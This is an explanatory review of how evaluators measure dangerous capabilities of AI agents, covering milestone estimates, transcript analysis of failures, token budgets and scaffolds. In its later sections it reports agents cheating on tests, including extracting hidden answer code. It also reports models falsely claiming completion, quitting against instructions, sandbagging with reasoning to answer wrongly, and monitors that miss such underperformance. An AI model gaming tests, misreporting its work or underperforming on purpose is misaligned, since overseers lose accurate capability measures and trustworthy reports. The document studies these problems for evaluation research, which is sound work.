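AISI reported the parts of replication separately. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), a Google DeepMind team had earlier tried to combine such scores into an estimate of the chance that an agent would complete a whole task. They divided each task into milestones that the agent had to pass in a fixed order. They started the agent at each milestone from a prepared state, as if it had passed the earlier ones, and recorded how often it succeeded. Multiplying these success rates gives the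 estimate.

The method is attractive because it needs far fewer runs. If an agent passes each of a task's two milestones 5 percent of the time, it completes the whole task once in 400 attempts. Evaluators who run the whole task 100 times then have a 78 percent chance of seeing no success, and only about five of their runs get far enough to test the second milestone.

Suppose they instead make 100 attempts at each milestone. This costs about the same, because each attempt covers only part of the task, and should produce about five successes per milestone. Multiplying the milestone success rates gives an estimate with a standard deviation of 0.16 percentage points, compared with 0.50 for the whole-task runs. Its variance, the square of the standard deviation, is almost ten times lower. Højmark and colleagues proved that using milestones never increases the variance, provided that the task really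 consists of a series of necessary milestones.

The results can look very reassuring. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues report that in the DeepMind test, where two early Gemini models failed all ten attempts at each of four milestones, the team's upper estimate for the chance of completing the task was below 1 in 2,700. By the same statistical method, evaluators who ran only the whole task would need about 10,000 failures in a row to reach such a low figure, while the DeepMind team needed 40 milestone failures for each model.

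Nearly all of that advantage comes from multiplying, which again depends on how closely success at one milestone is tied to success at the others. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite an older result from reliability engineering that allows for any amount of dependence between the parts. Applied to the same 40 failures, it gives an upper limit of only about 9 percent on the chance of completing the task. The two figures come from different statistical methods, but the assumption about dependence accounts for almost all of the difference. An evaluator who can't defend that assumption can conclude only that the chance is less than 1 in 10, which is much less useful when the task is dangerous.

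### How the method did on tasks with known answers

In 2024, Højmark and colleagues tested the method on ten harmless tasks where they could measure the true success rate, such as debugging a short program or following clues through a series of folders. They did this work in MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. They used GPT-4o for most of the tasks and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo for some of the easier ones.

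The researchers chose tasks in which each part depended on the one before, which should have suited the milestone method. They ran every task 100 times from start to finish and every milestone 100 times separately. They usually started each milestone run from a state the agent itself had reached by completing the previous milestone.

The method worked well when they graded the whole-task runs strictly, counting a run as a success only if the agent submitted the correct value for every milestone in the correct order. The true success rate was then outside the method's 97.5 percent confidence interval on only one of the ten tasks. When they counted any run with the correct final answer as a success, the true rate was outside the interval on seven of the ten tasks, and the method underestimated it on all seven.

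One of these tasks was to calculate quantities of freon, a refrigerant, under various conditions.

| Measure of GPT-4o's success on the freon task | Result |
|---|---|
| Whole-task runs with every milestone correct and in order | 58% |
| Milestone success rates multiplied together | 56%, with an upper limit of 65% |
| Whole-task runs with the correct final answer | 91% |
| Estimate from an expert's hints | 0.2% |

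The milestone estimate is very close to the strict success rate, so the multiplication added little error here. The problem is that the agent could reach the correct answer without following the evaluators' path. An evaluator who used the 65 percent upper limit to decide whether this agent was safe would have been badly wrong, because only the final result matters to anyone the agent might harm.

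The count of seven makes the method look slightly worse than it was. On two of the seven tasks, the true rate was less than two percentage points above the upper limit, and a rate measured from 100 runs can easily be wrong by more than that. But measurement error is too small to explain the larger misses. On the task with the clues in folders, the method's estimate was 39 percent, while the agent found the correct final answer 79 percent of the time.

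Ordinary tasks often allow more than one route. People can solve crossword clues in almost any order, a programmer with several bugs can often start with any of them, and there are many ways to build the same website. Højmark and colleagues expected the underestimate to grow as tasks became more complex, because a fixed list of milestones would cover less of what an agent might do. They thought the method suited one of DeepMind's tasks, setting up a Bitcoin wallet, because it was hard to imagine doing that in any other order.

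The method tends to be wrong in the direction that matters most for safety, and it doesn't help evaluators support the premise that no other path leads to the same harm.

### Where the evaluators start the agent

Under strict grading, the milestone method still failed on one task, for a different reason. GPT-3.5 Turbo had to modify a simple program, run it, and modify it again according to the output. It passed the first milestone in only seven of 100 attempts, and all seven solutions were poor. Attempts at the second milestone started from those solutions and mostly failed. The method therefore estimated a success rate of 0.1 percent, while the agent completed the task 1 percent of the time under strict grading and 3 percent of the time when judged by its final answer.

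When the researchers reran the second milestone from a human-written solution, the estimate rose to 4.3 percent. The model and the milestones were the same, but the estimate was more than forty times as high because the agent began from better work. In early experiments, however, human-written starting points sometimes improved the agent's results and sometimes worsened them, so they aren't a reliable remedy.

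This was only one task, but it was the only one of the ten with a true success rate of a few percent or less, which is the range evaluators of dangerous capabilities care about most. The other nine tasks had higher rates, which are easier to measure and may be a poor guide to how large the error would be on a task that an agent almost never completes.

Setting milestones can also make a test too easy. To grade an agent's progress automatically, evaluators generally have to ask it for particular intermediate results, which reveals part of the plan. This doesn't matter much if the hard part is carrying out the steps, but if the hard part is deciding what to do, the test may overestimate the agent's ability.

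Even with only one route and realistic starting points, an evaluator may need millions of failures. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate how many failed test attempts would be enough to show, at 97.5 percent confidence, that an agent has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of completing a four-milestone task within a million attempts. The number is about 1,200 if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning and about 16 million if the agent keeps its progress.

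They also work out how evaluators should divide their attempts among the parts of a task to keep the total as low as possible. When the acceptable risk is very small, nearly all the attempts should go to the parts that the agent would still rarely get through within its budget. Parts that it would almost certainly get through sooner or later add almost nothing to the safety argument. In RepliBench, the most useful task families for showing safety are those where the models still fail, and repeating those tests many times would help evaluators more than adding more tests of renting a server.

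### Scores based on an expert's hints

If an agent never passes a milestone, its measured success rate there is zero, and the evaluators can't tell whether it was close. The DeepMind team measured how much help the agent needed in these cases. Each time the agent had to act, they generated several possible actions and ranked them by how likely the model was to produce them. An expert went down the list and chose the first action that seemed to make progress, and the agent continued from there.

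The score depends on how far down the list the expert had to go. Choosing the action in position *i* counts as log₂(*i*(*i* + 1)) bits of help, which is the same as multiplying the agent's estimated chance of success by 1/(*i*(*i* + 1)). That factor is 1/2 for the first action on the list, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third. The factors for all positions add up to 1, so the method treats them as the chances that the useful action is in each position.

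Even a trivial step halves the estimate based on an expert's hints. One of the ten tasks in the study by Højmark and colleagues had eight milestones, in which the agent only had to submit the number 1, then keep doubling the number and submitting the result. GPT-3.5 Turbo completed this task 96 percent of the time, but the estimate was 0.4 percent, which is 100 percent halved eight times.

The scores don't even reliably rank tasks by difficulty. The same model completed the program-editing task only 1 percent of the time under strict grading, but that task's score was 0.8 percent, twice the score for the doubling task. Across all ten tasks, Højmark and colleagues found that the scores were consistently too low and correlated little with the true success rates.

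A better conversion from bits to probabilities would not solve this. Suppose evaluators keep adding trivial steps, such as printing a greeting, to the end of an easy task. The agent's real chance of success hardly changes, but each step adds at least one bit of help to the count. Eventually the easy task has as many bits as a very hard one, and no formula that uses only the number of bits can give the correct success rate for both.

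The expert's choices still usefully describe what the agent lacked. They can also reveal behaviour an agent rarely shows, and the method works on tasks that don't divide neatly into milestones. But a very low score from this method is no reason to think the agent is unlikely to succeed.

The researchers also tried a replacement, in which the expert works out what share of the possible actions would make progress at each step and then continues from the best one. Multiplying those shares gave estimates much closer to the true rates on most of the tasks. On the freon task, the estimate was 24 percent, but GPT-4o found the correct final answer 91 percent of the time. The researchers knew of no method other than running the whole task that they would trust for a critical decision.

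These experiments used models that are well out of date, and none of the tasks was dangerous, so the errors may be much larger or smaller for current agents. The halving problem comes from the formula and would affect any model. Unlisted routes are probably a greater problem with current agents, because a more capable agent can usually find more ways to do the same thing.

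## What the transcripts of failed runs show

Evaluators need to know why an agent failed to judge what the failure implies about safety, but a score shows only how often it failed. *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes an agent that writes software for testing other agents. It failed 15 of 40 tasks when built on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and 14 when built on the stronger Sonnet 4.5. The scores were similar, but the causes differed. Nine of the 14 Sonnet failures came from one default setting in a software library, and the code in all nine worked once someone changed the setting by hand. That change alone could have raised the Sonnet version's successes from 26 to 35. The Haiku failures had several unrelated causes, including misused functions and faulty date arithmetic, so no single change would have fixed most of them.

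Evaluators look for the causes of a failed run in its transcript, the record of everything the model read, wrote and did. The transcript often includes the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that evaluators who don't read transcripts cannot tell an agent's mistakes from faults in the test.

### METR's three kinds of failure

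In March 2024 METR published guidelines for handling the failures that evaluators find in transcripts. The guidelines divide these failures into "spurious" failures, "real" failures and "tradeoffs".

A spurious failure is unrelated to the model's underlying ability. A bug fix, a small change to the scaffold, or a little more training would remove it, and the same fix would work on nearly all other tasks. METR's examples include a scaffold that accidentally cuts off the task instructions, a refusal on ethical grounds, and an agent that submits an unchecked answer with plenty of its token budget left.

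A real failure has no obvious fix, and the evaluators can't tell whether more work on the agent would remove it. For instance, the model may reason wrongly about a difficult technical idea or struggle to use information from earlier in the run.

A failure caused by a tradeoff is easy to fix on the task at hand, but the fix may cause problems on other tasks. For example, an agent might check each step so carefully that it runs out of tokens. Telling it to check less would help on that task but could lead to mistakes on others.

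| Kind of failure | What evaluators do on practice tasks | What they do on test tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | Fix every one | Fix it and rerun, correct it by hand and continue, or count the run as a success |
| Real | Try to fix it | Count it as a failure |
| Tradeoff | Look for a fix that works generally | Count what remains as a failure, or treat it as spurious |

The phishing agent's loop on a sign-up page could belong to more than one of these classes. If the browsing tool displayed the page wrongly, the failure was a tradeoff, because special code for one website doesn't help with others. If the model habitually repeated useless actions, the failure was spurious. If the website blocked the agent as an automated visitor, METR would also call the failure spurious, as a fault in the task. That makes sense for measuring a model's ability, but such blocking would also obstruct a real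 attack, so an evaluator who wants to know whether the attack would succeed has to consider it separately.

METR suggests recognising a bad habit by whether an attentive person with no special expertise could spot and correct it, and whether the agent keeps erring in the same direction. An agent that always underestimates how hard tasks are has a habit that a little training could change, but one that errs in both directions has poor judgement, which is a real limit on its ability.

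Evaluators could abuse this discretion, so METR wants a third party to read the transcripts and check that every failure counted in the score has an explanation. If the score falls significantly after evaluators exclude or rerun "spurious" failures, METR treats that as a sign that they are gaming the test. METR described the scheme as informed guesswork. It had not yet carried out a full evaluation this way or tested by experiment whether the three kinds of failure behave differently.

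### Errors in both directions

Suppose an agent fails 60 of 100 tasks and the evaluators judge 42 of those failures spurious. If they count the 42 as successes, the score rises from 40 to 82 percent. If half of the 42 reflected real limits, the right figure is 61 percent, and the evaluators have overstated the agent's ability by 21 percentage points. If they had corrected nothing, they would have understated it by the same amount.

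METR's *Resources* acknowledges both errors. It adds that the method can still underestimate a model whose limitations are easy to fix but never appear as a distinct failure.

For a release decision, evaluators have good reason to treat doubtful failures as spurious, because underestimating a model may lead a developer to release something dangerous, while overestimating it may lead to unneeded safeguards. But if evaluators use the score as a baseline for later models, an inflated score makes the next improvement look smaller than it is.

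Counting a failed run as a success because its error could be corrected assumes that nothing later in the task would have stopped the agent. In METR's 2023 pilot, agents that received ready-made accounts still failed most of the harder tasks. Correcting the error by hand and letting the agent continue takes more work, but it shows whether the agent fails at a later step.

### An evaluation that set no upper bound

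Sometimes so many failures look spurious that evaluators can't correct them all. In September 2024 METR reported that two OpenAI models, o1-preview and o1-mini, had done no better than the best public model it had already evaluated, but METR "could not confidently upper-bound their capabilities".

The same problem arose with the full o1 model, which OpenAI released that December. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* (2024), reproduces METR's findings from the safety document that OpenAI published with the model. Using a scaffold tailored to it, o1 performed about as well as people who had two hours for each task. METR did not consider this a good upper bound, for several reasons:

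- Its first efforts to tailor the scaffold had produced a significant improvement.
- About 70 percent of the remaining failures still looked spurious, including failures to use the tools correctly.
- METR didn't know which tool formats OpenAI had used in training.
- The model had solved a reasoning task on which METR had never seen a public model succeed.

A developer could not reasonably have based an inability argument on that score. The result fell short of METR's own standard for elicitation because anyone who knew the right tool format could have made an obvious improvement. OpenAI knew the format, so it could easily have removed this doubt.

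Mowshowitz worried that such problems would lead evaluators to systematically underestimate new models. The concern is reasonable, because evaluators are least familiar with a new model's behavior just before its release, when the developer most needs the result.

### How far later corrections moved the score

METR had better information for its November 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. OpenAI assured METR that it had shared any methods or internal tools known to improve performance drastically. METR estimated the model's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, meaning that the agent succeeds half the time on tasks that take humans that long.

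METR staff then read many failed runs from an earlier version of the model. Some failures seemed genuine, but others came from tasks that had ambiguous instructions or relied on something the agent didn't have. Removing seven faulty tasks raised the horizon by about 28 percent, to 3 hours 28 minutes. The horizon of the older GPT-5 rose by the same proportion, so the faults had not hidden an unusual advance in the new model.

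A 28 percent correction is small compared with the uncertainty in the original estimate, which ranged from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. It didn't change METR's conclusion that the model posed a low risk of replicating or of automating AI research. METR also pointed out that reading only failed runs biases the result upwards, because it misses undeserved successes.

Test faults had a much larger effect on τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent plays an airline's customer-service representative. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* examines this test. The researchers looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, especially tasks that stronger agents failed more often than weaker ones. They found errors in 25 of the test's 50 tasks. In some, the expected answer contradicted the policy that the agent had to follow. On average, 13 models succeeded in all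 five attempts on 20.8 percent of the full set of tasks and 40 percent of the 25 tasks without identified errors.

Those two figures imply an average of about 1.6 percent on the flawed half. The doubling therefore shows that half of the test provided almost no information about the agents' ability, not that they would have passed corrected versions of the flawed tasks. An evaluator looking only at the scores would have mistaken failures on the flawed tasks for limits of the models.

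Evaluators also have to decide how to score runs in which an agent cheats by exploiting a fault in the test or breaking its rules. METR normally marks successful cheating as failure, which affected 14 of 385 runs with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, cheating was so common that the result depended almost entirely on how METR classified it.

| Treatment of the runs | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | GPT-5.6 Sol |
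|---|---|---|
| Count cheating as failure | about 2.7 hours | 11.3 hours |
| Discard the cheating runs | not reported | 71 hours |
| Count cheating as success | about 3.8 hours | over 270 hours |

METR did not consider any of the three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol a robust measurement. Discarding the cheating runs left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the resulting uncertainty range was 13 to 11,400 hours. METR used the long-term trend and scores OpenAI had shared from other tests to judge that the model was not significantly beyond other leading models.

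A run marked as a failure for cheating can't show whether the agent could have solved the task honestly. The cheating may even be evidence of a dangerous ability. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer. The ability to get information that someone meant to keep hidden is relevant to assessing the risk of cyberattacks, even though the run scores zero on the task.

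### Runs that fail without showing inability

Some agents fail because they don't seriously attempt the task. AISI's post on RepliBench, the set of replication tests, reports that models sometimes claimed to have completed a task when they had taken no action. Some noticed that they were in a simulation and refused to continue. Others skipped parts of a task that seemed ethically dubious, submitted incomplete solutions, or ended their runs early despite instructions not to. The post gives no counts, so readers can't tell how much this behaviour lowered scores on the parts of replication that looked like bottlenecks.

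METR's guidelines treat refusals and most early stopping as spurious failures, because a little further training would probably remove them. Other evaluators count refusals in the score. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) does this in its runs of Cybench, a set of 40 cybersecurity exercises, but also reports the refusal rate separately, so readers can estimate the success rate without refusals. If an agent succeeds in 50 percent of runs and refuses in another 10 percent, that rate would be between 50 and 60 percent, provided that the other runs stayed the same.

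Even a separate refusal rate depends on recognising refusals, which can be difficult. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, investigated unexpectedly low Cybench scores by reading a sample of transcripts. They found agents that declined key steps as "too dangerous" or stopped halfway. A search for words such as "sorry" missed many refusals because models phrased them in different ways.

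The researchers then had a language model sort whole transcripts into four groups: no refusal, partial refusal, indirect refusal and critical refusal. In a partial refusal, the agent objects but still makes meaningful progress. *Beyond Success Rate* ends a run at the first refusal it detects, so it could record a failure for an agent that would have succeeded.

Indirect refusals are the hardest to interpret. Dubois and colleagues found that some models gave up early, saying that the exercise was unsolvable or that the test environment was broken, and classed this as indirect refusal. In a check on 400 samples, their automated classifier matched a researcher's labels 99 percent of the time. This agreement does not show that the labels correctly explain the failures, because an agent that calls a task unsolvable may be avoiding it or may have run out of ideas.

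False claims of success are easier to detect. *ResearchEnvBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can set up software for research, makes each agent report what now works and then checks the report with hidden tests. A mismatch proves the claim was false, but not whether the model was careless, overconfident or trying to avoid the work. Those explanations imply different things about what the model could do with better instructions.

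Refusals still matter for safety, because users are less likely to carry out an attack if the model reliably refuses to help. But a developer relying on refusals has to show that they would withstand users who try to get around them, and a capability test that only records a failure doesn't show this.

### Looking for deliberate underperformance

Sandbagging is more worrying than open refusal because a model that deliberately does badly can appear to have tried. AISI used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 transcripts from its past tests for signs of sandbagging. The monitor found no stated intention to underperform in any model's chain of thought. In a few cases, models noticed that they were being evaluated and acted differently.

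Finding no stated intentions in 2,700 runs would limit the true rate to about 0.1 percent at 95 percent confidence, if the runs were independent and the monitor had been certain to catch every stated intention. This low limit applies only to models that write down their intentions. It is also an average over past tests, so one model could have a much higher rate than the rest.

In its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR searched a smaller set of 81 transcripts with a visible chain of thought. Its monitor flagged seven runs, and human readers judged all seven to be false alarms. The monitor had previously caught 79 percent of artificial examples of sandbagging, so it could miss about one in five even when the signs were there. METR called its evidence weak, and it thought serious sandbagging was unlikely partly for other reasons, such as the model's low reliability on long tasks and its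 agreement with the expected trend.

AISI has also confirmed that models can sandbag when told to, doing worse on tests of dangerous abilities while performing normally on harmless ones. Automated monitors sometimes miss this. They were less accurate on harder tasks, perhaps because models make more genuine mistakes there, which look like deliberate ones. This is a serious weakness for safety testing, which relies on hard tasks.

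There is much less evidence that models do this without instruction. AISI wrote in December 2025 that researchers had not yet detected unprompted sandbagging during evaluations. However, *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* cites a transcript in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should answer physics questions incorrectly because doing too well would bring a penalty. Whether this contradicts AISI's statement depends on how strongly a test can hint at such a penalty before the behaviour counts as prompted. Either way, a model has produced this kind of reasoning, so evaluators can't dismiss the possibility that a model failed on purpose.

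For most failed runs, a spurious failure or a real limit on the model's ability is still a more likely explanation than sandbagging. Evaluators have found many examples of both, and very few of models underperforming on purpose.

### What a transcript leaves out

A transcript contains only the reasoning that a model writes down. AISI expects that more capable models may complete complicated tasks with fewer written steps, which would leave readers less to examine. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. METR said it could become more concerned if later models showed much less misconduct, since they might have learned to evade detection. Transcripts that show no misconduct are therefore harder to interpret than those that do.

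Evaluators also can't read every transcript, so they increasingly use language models to read them. Dubois and colleagues list basic open questions about this practice, including how much the models' reliability falls as transcripts get longer and which patterns in a transcript predict success or failure.

Even a careful human reader can be wrong about why a run failed. An agent that gives up just after a tool error might have failed even without the error. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* advises against causal claims unless researchers have designed an experiment to test them. A transcript may show that an agent ran out of tokens two steps from the end, but researchers have to rerun it with more tokens to find out whether it would have finished.

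## Experiments with larger budgets and better scaffolds

In a test reported in *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), agents had 5 million tokens per attempt to turn their own abilities into a cheap, reusable tool, and 21 runs ended because they ran out of tokens. The researchers repeated all 21 with the same settings but without the token limit. Some agents did much better, but most still fell short, and other agents in the original test had produced poor tools with tokens left. The token limit had caused some of the failures, but only the reruns could show which ones.

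Other researchers have done the same thing on a larger scale, keeping the model fixed and changing the budget or the scaffold.

### Larger budgets on cybersecurity tasks

Until late 2025, evaluators had good reason to keep token budgets small. Many agents lost track of what they had done or couldn't recover from mistakes, so extra tokens mostly added cost. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, this has changed. AISI and the security company Irregular each ran some of their private cybersecurity tasks with very large limits, on models released in November 2025 and on older ones. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 iterations of the agent's loop. Both condensed the earlier parts of the agent's record of its work as it grew, because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once.

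Newer models gained more from larger budgets than older models did. Models released since November 2025 could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget. The agents solved about 8 percent of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so an evaluator who had stopped at 10 million would have recorded them as failures.

The success rates AISI measured rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30 percent with 50 million. If the rise between those two points is logarithmic, each fivefold increase in budget adds 12.5 points.

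| Tokens per attempt | Success rate | Rough cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 5% | $0.40 |
| 10 million | 17.5% | $2 |
| 50 million | 30% | $10 |
| 250 million | 42.5% | $50 |
| 1.25 billion | 55% | $250 |

The success rates at 2 million and 50 million tokens are AISI's hypothetical figures, while the $10 is the real average cost of its runs at the 50 million token limit. The other figures assume that the line stays straight and that cost rises in proportion to the budget. The line must eventually flatten because a success rate can't exceed 100 percent, but *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports no plateau on AISI's simulated networks.

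A rise from 5 to 30 percent could take a model past a capability threshold, and an attacker could easily afford the difference in cost. AISI's most expensive run cost less than $60, and Irregular's hardest tasks cost up to about $100 per run. Evaluators pay more because they need many tasks and several attempts at each. Even so, at $10 a run, five attempts at each of 71 tasks (the number in the cybersecurity set McFadyen and colleagues used) would cost $3,550, which is very little for a company deciding whether to release a model.

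AISI and Irregular had enough runs to show that success rises with budget, but too few to measure the success rates precisely. They also couldn't say how much of the gain came from the models and how much from the scaffold.

### Longer tasks need more tokens

In a later analysis of 78 of its own cybersecurity tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, AISI compared the time a skilled person needs for each task with the fewest tokens any agent had needed to solve it. The number of tokens rose roughly in proportion to the human time, although individual tasks varied a lot. An agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour-long task, and billions for a week's work.

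A fixed limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. This is awkward for safety testing, because a serious attack is usually a long task. AISI estimates that raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthens the time horizon of the best models on its cybersecurity tasks from about 2 hours to about 14. (This horizon is for 80 percent success, which is stricter than the 50 percent that METR usually reports.)

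Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark developed with METR, gives agents enough budget for much longer work. Agents must rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines in 14 hours for $251, and its version passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests. Epoch AI thinks the same job would take an engineer without AI between 2 and 17 weeks. Many software benchmarks allow only $1 to $10 per attempt, so they would have stopped this run at 4 percent of its total cost or less.

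The model may have seen the original program during training, which would have made rebuilding it easier. But Epoch AI found that agents rebuilt several programs that showed no sign of memorisation, and failed on some that did.

A large budget doesn't guarantee success. Attempts at the 20 software tasks in *SWE-Marathon* (2026) used 27.2 million tokens on average, and the best agents still solved fewer than 30 percent of the tasks.

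### Where extra tokens added little

AISI warned in its March 2026 report with Irregular that software tasks might not follow the same pattern, citing results from METR. In METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), a researcher raised the token limit for an agent built on Claude Opus 4.5 from 8 million to 32 million, and the agent's time horizon barely changed.

McFadyen and colleagues then compared several subjects using one scaffold. They gave six models far more tokens than usual and measured the average gain beyond the largest budget other evaluators commonly used.

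| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
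| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Software agents do benefit from more tokens, even though this table shows little or no gain for them. AISI found that performance on the two software tests, TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro, improved by about 25 percent as the budget rose from 1 million to 10 million tokens. The table shows less because the usual budgets for these tests were already very large and gave agents most of the tokens they could use, and neither larger budget was even double the usual one.

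HealthBench is a better example of a real plateau. Raising the budget to more than 600 times the usual amount barely improved performance. The model answered medical questions without tools, so it had little opportunity to test its answers and find mistakes. McFadyen and colleagues caution that another scaffold might do better, and that the grading model may have been unable to detect further improvement.

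How a run ends partly indicates whether more tokens would help. McFadyen and colleagues let agents submit answers repeatedly and stopped a run when an agent kept repeating essentially the same answer. When the agents were also told whether each answer was correct, about 39 percent of failed runs on TerminalBench ended because the tokens ran out, compared with only about 1 percent on SWE-Bench Pro. Almost all the other failed SWE-Bench Pro runs ended in repetition, and an agent that keeps submitting the same wrong answer needs something other than a larger budget.

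Even an agent that runs out of tokens may gain little from a larger budget. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes an unnamed "Model E" that reached its limit of 2.5 million tokens on about 81 percent of the Cybench tasks it failed. Doubling the limit made almost no difference, apparently because the model was verbose. However, one doubling is a weak test, since in AISI's illustration it would add only about five percentage points.

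Scores can also barely change with more reasoning and then rise sharply. *Claw-Eval* (2026) varied the amount of reasoning that two models did on 161 general tasks, counting a task as solved only if the agent succeeded in all three attempts. Gemini 3.1 Pro improved by about 2 points between the low and medium settings, then by nearly 22 points between medium and high. GPT-5.4's score varied by no more than 3.7 points across the settings. An evaluator who had tested Gemini only at the two lower settings would have concluded that more reasoning hardly helped it.

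### One long attempt or several short ones

An evaluator could use 50 million tokens for one long attempt or for 25 short attempts of 2 million each. If an agent had an independent 5 percent chance of success on each short attempt, it would succeed at least once in 25 attempts about 72 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent for a single long attempt in AISI's illustration.

But a 5 percent average can also mean that the agent always solves one task in 20 and never solves the rest. In that case, 25 short attempts would solve only 5 percent of the tasks. Repeating short attempts can't solve a task that takes more than 2 million tokens.

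McFadyen and colleagues measured the effect of dividing a fixed budget among ten attempts and counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. On Humanity's Last Exam, the average score rose from 42 to 61 percent. On SWE-Bench Pro, where agents work step by step on a body of code, it rose only from 67 to 70 percent, and ten attempts did better than one only when each had more than 2 million tokens. Evaluators testing long tasks therefore need long runs as well as many short ones.

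Repeated attempts at a task can keep producing gains after a single attempt has stopped improving. *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, a post by the METR researcher joelbkr, describes the organisation's early results on RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning research tasks. Scores kept rising as the number of attempts grew, although METR staff had thought the tasks were far beyond the models of the time and had expected scores to level off. The post also reports that on another test, with a ten-hour limit, several models stopped after two to four hours on average, even though longer runs tended to score better.

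### How much a better scaffold adds

On SWE-bench, a public test of software engineering, AISI compared agents that ran the strongest available model in a very simple scaffold with agents that used the best scaffold any outside developer had built. The agents with better scaffolds consistently scored higher. Their advantage was largest in late 2024, when the better scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40 percent. New models with the simple scaffold didn't match the best agents of the previous generation.

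The gap later narrowed. AISI doesn't know whether scaffolds had become less important, whether the test had become too easy to show a difference, or whether developers needed time to build scaffolds for the newest models. The comparison may overstate what an ordinary evaluator would gain from a better scaffold, because it takes the best of many attempts by developers who could tune their scaffolds to a public test.

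In 2026, METR compared Claude Code and Codex, the programming scaffolds that Anthropic and OpenAI built for their own models, with its own general-purpose scaffolds. It found no statistically significant difference for either model it tested. When METR repeatedly resampled its results, Claude Code came out ahead for Opus 4.5 in 50.7 percent of samples, and Codex came out ahead for GPT-5 in 14.5 percent.

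Both products are meant for people who check in on the work, and GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help to a user who wasn't there. METR also thought it had adapted the products only roughly and that small changes might produce moderate gains. So its result is good evidence that a popular commercial scaffold won't necessarily beat a simple one, but weaker evidence that no scaffold would.

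Much larger differences appeared on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why GPT-5.6 Sol did badly. The official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and, when the record grew too long, deleted the oldest part. The model had to work out the game again at each move. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the agent wrote a sixth as many tokens.

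OpenAI has a commercial interest in showing that its own settings work best, but ARC Prize, which runs the test, later found a similar effect. Its report *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's score as 62.7 percent with the standard scaffold and 99.9 percent with one that used OpenAI's memory features. The run with the memory features also cost less, about $19,000 instead of $26,000.

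Increasing the model's reasoning effort also raised its score on the standard scaffold, from 17.5 percent at the low setting to 62.7 percent at the maximum. With the better memory, the model scored 98 percent even at low effort. An evaluator who changed only the effort might have mistaken 62.7 percent for close to the model's limit.

In June 2026, researchers tested whether such general changes also help on optimisation tasks, where an agent repeatedly revises its work to improve a score. An agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 had to write instructions for a smaller model that produced poems. A judge with hidden preferences rated the poems, and the agent could request only a limited number of ratings. General prompting and a different scaffold together roughly doubled the agent's scores at every budget tested.

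Telling the agent that high scores were achievable made it learn more from each rating, but didn't make it request more ratings. The best scaffold replaced the agent whenever it tried to finish with a fresh copy, which had a summary of the earlier work and carried on for longer.

Telling the same agent to continue didn't work nearly as well. In 13 of 15 such runs, the agent said at some point that it had run out of useful ideas, with more than half of its ratings unused on average. Fresh copies went on to reach higher scores on the same tasks. An agent's statement that nothing more can be done is therefore poor evidence that it has reached its limit.

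The tasks were harmless and had graded scores, and most of the experiments used one model. Doubling such a score isn't the same as completing a task the agent had always failed. But neither change relied on special knowledge of the task, so evaluators could try something similar on other tests without needing a different method for each.

### Comparing elicitation with further training

METR tried to measure the elicitation gap much earlier, in 2024, with models that are now long out of date. It gave agents built on GPT-4 a set of 195 fairly easy tasks, such as repairing a server or answering difficult questions. Before OpenAI trained the model to follow instructions, it succeeded 5 percent of the time. With the same simple scaffold, the version OpenAI released in June 2023 succeeded about 30 percent of the time. METR put the gain at 26 percentage points, comparable to the gain from replacing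 GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4.

METR then added better prompts and tools, and trained a second model on nearly 9,000 human ratings to choose the best of eight possible actions at each step. These changes raised the success rate by only another 8 points, to 38 percent, and the increase wasn't statistically significant. Two publicly available agents did worse than METR's simplest one, so a more elaborate scaffold can also hide a model's ability.

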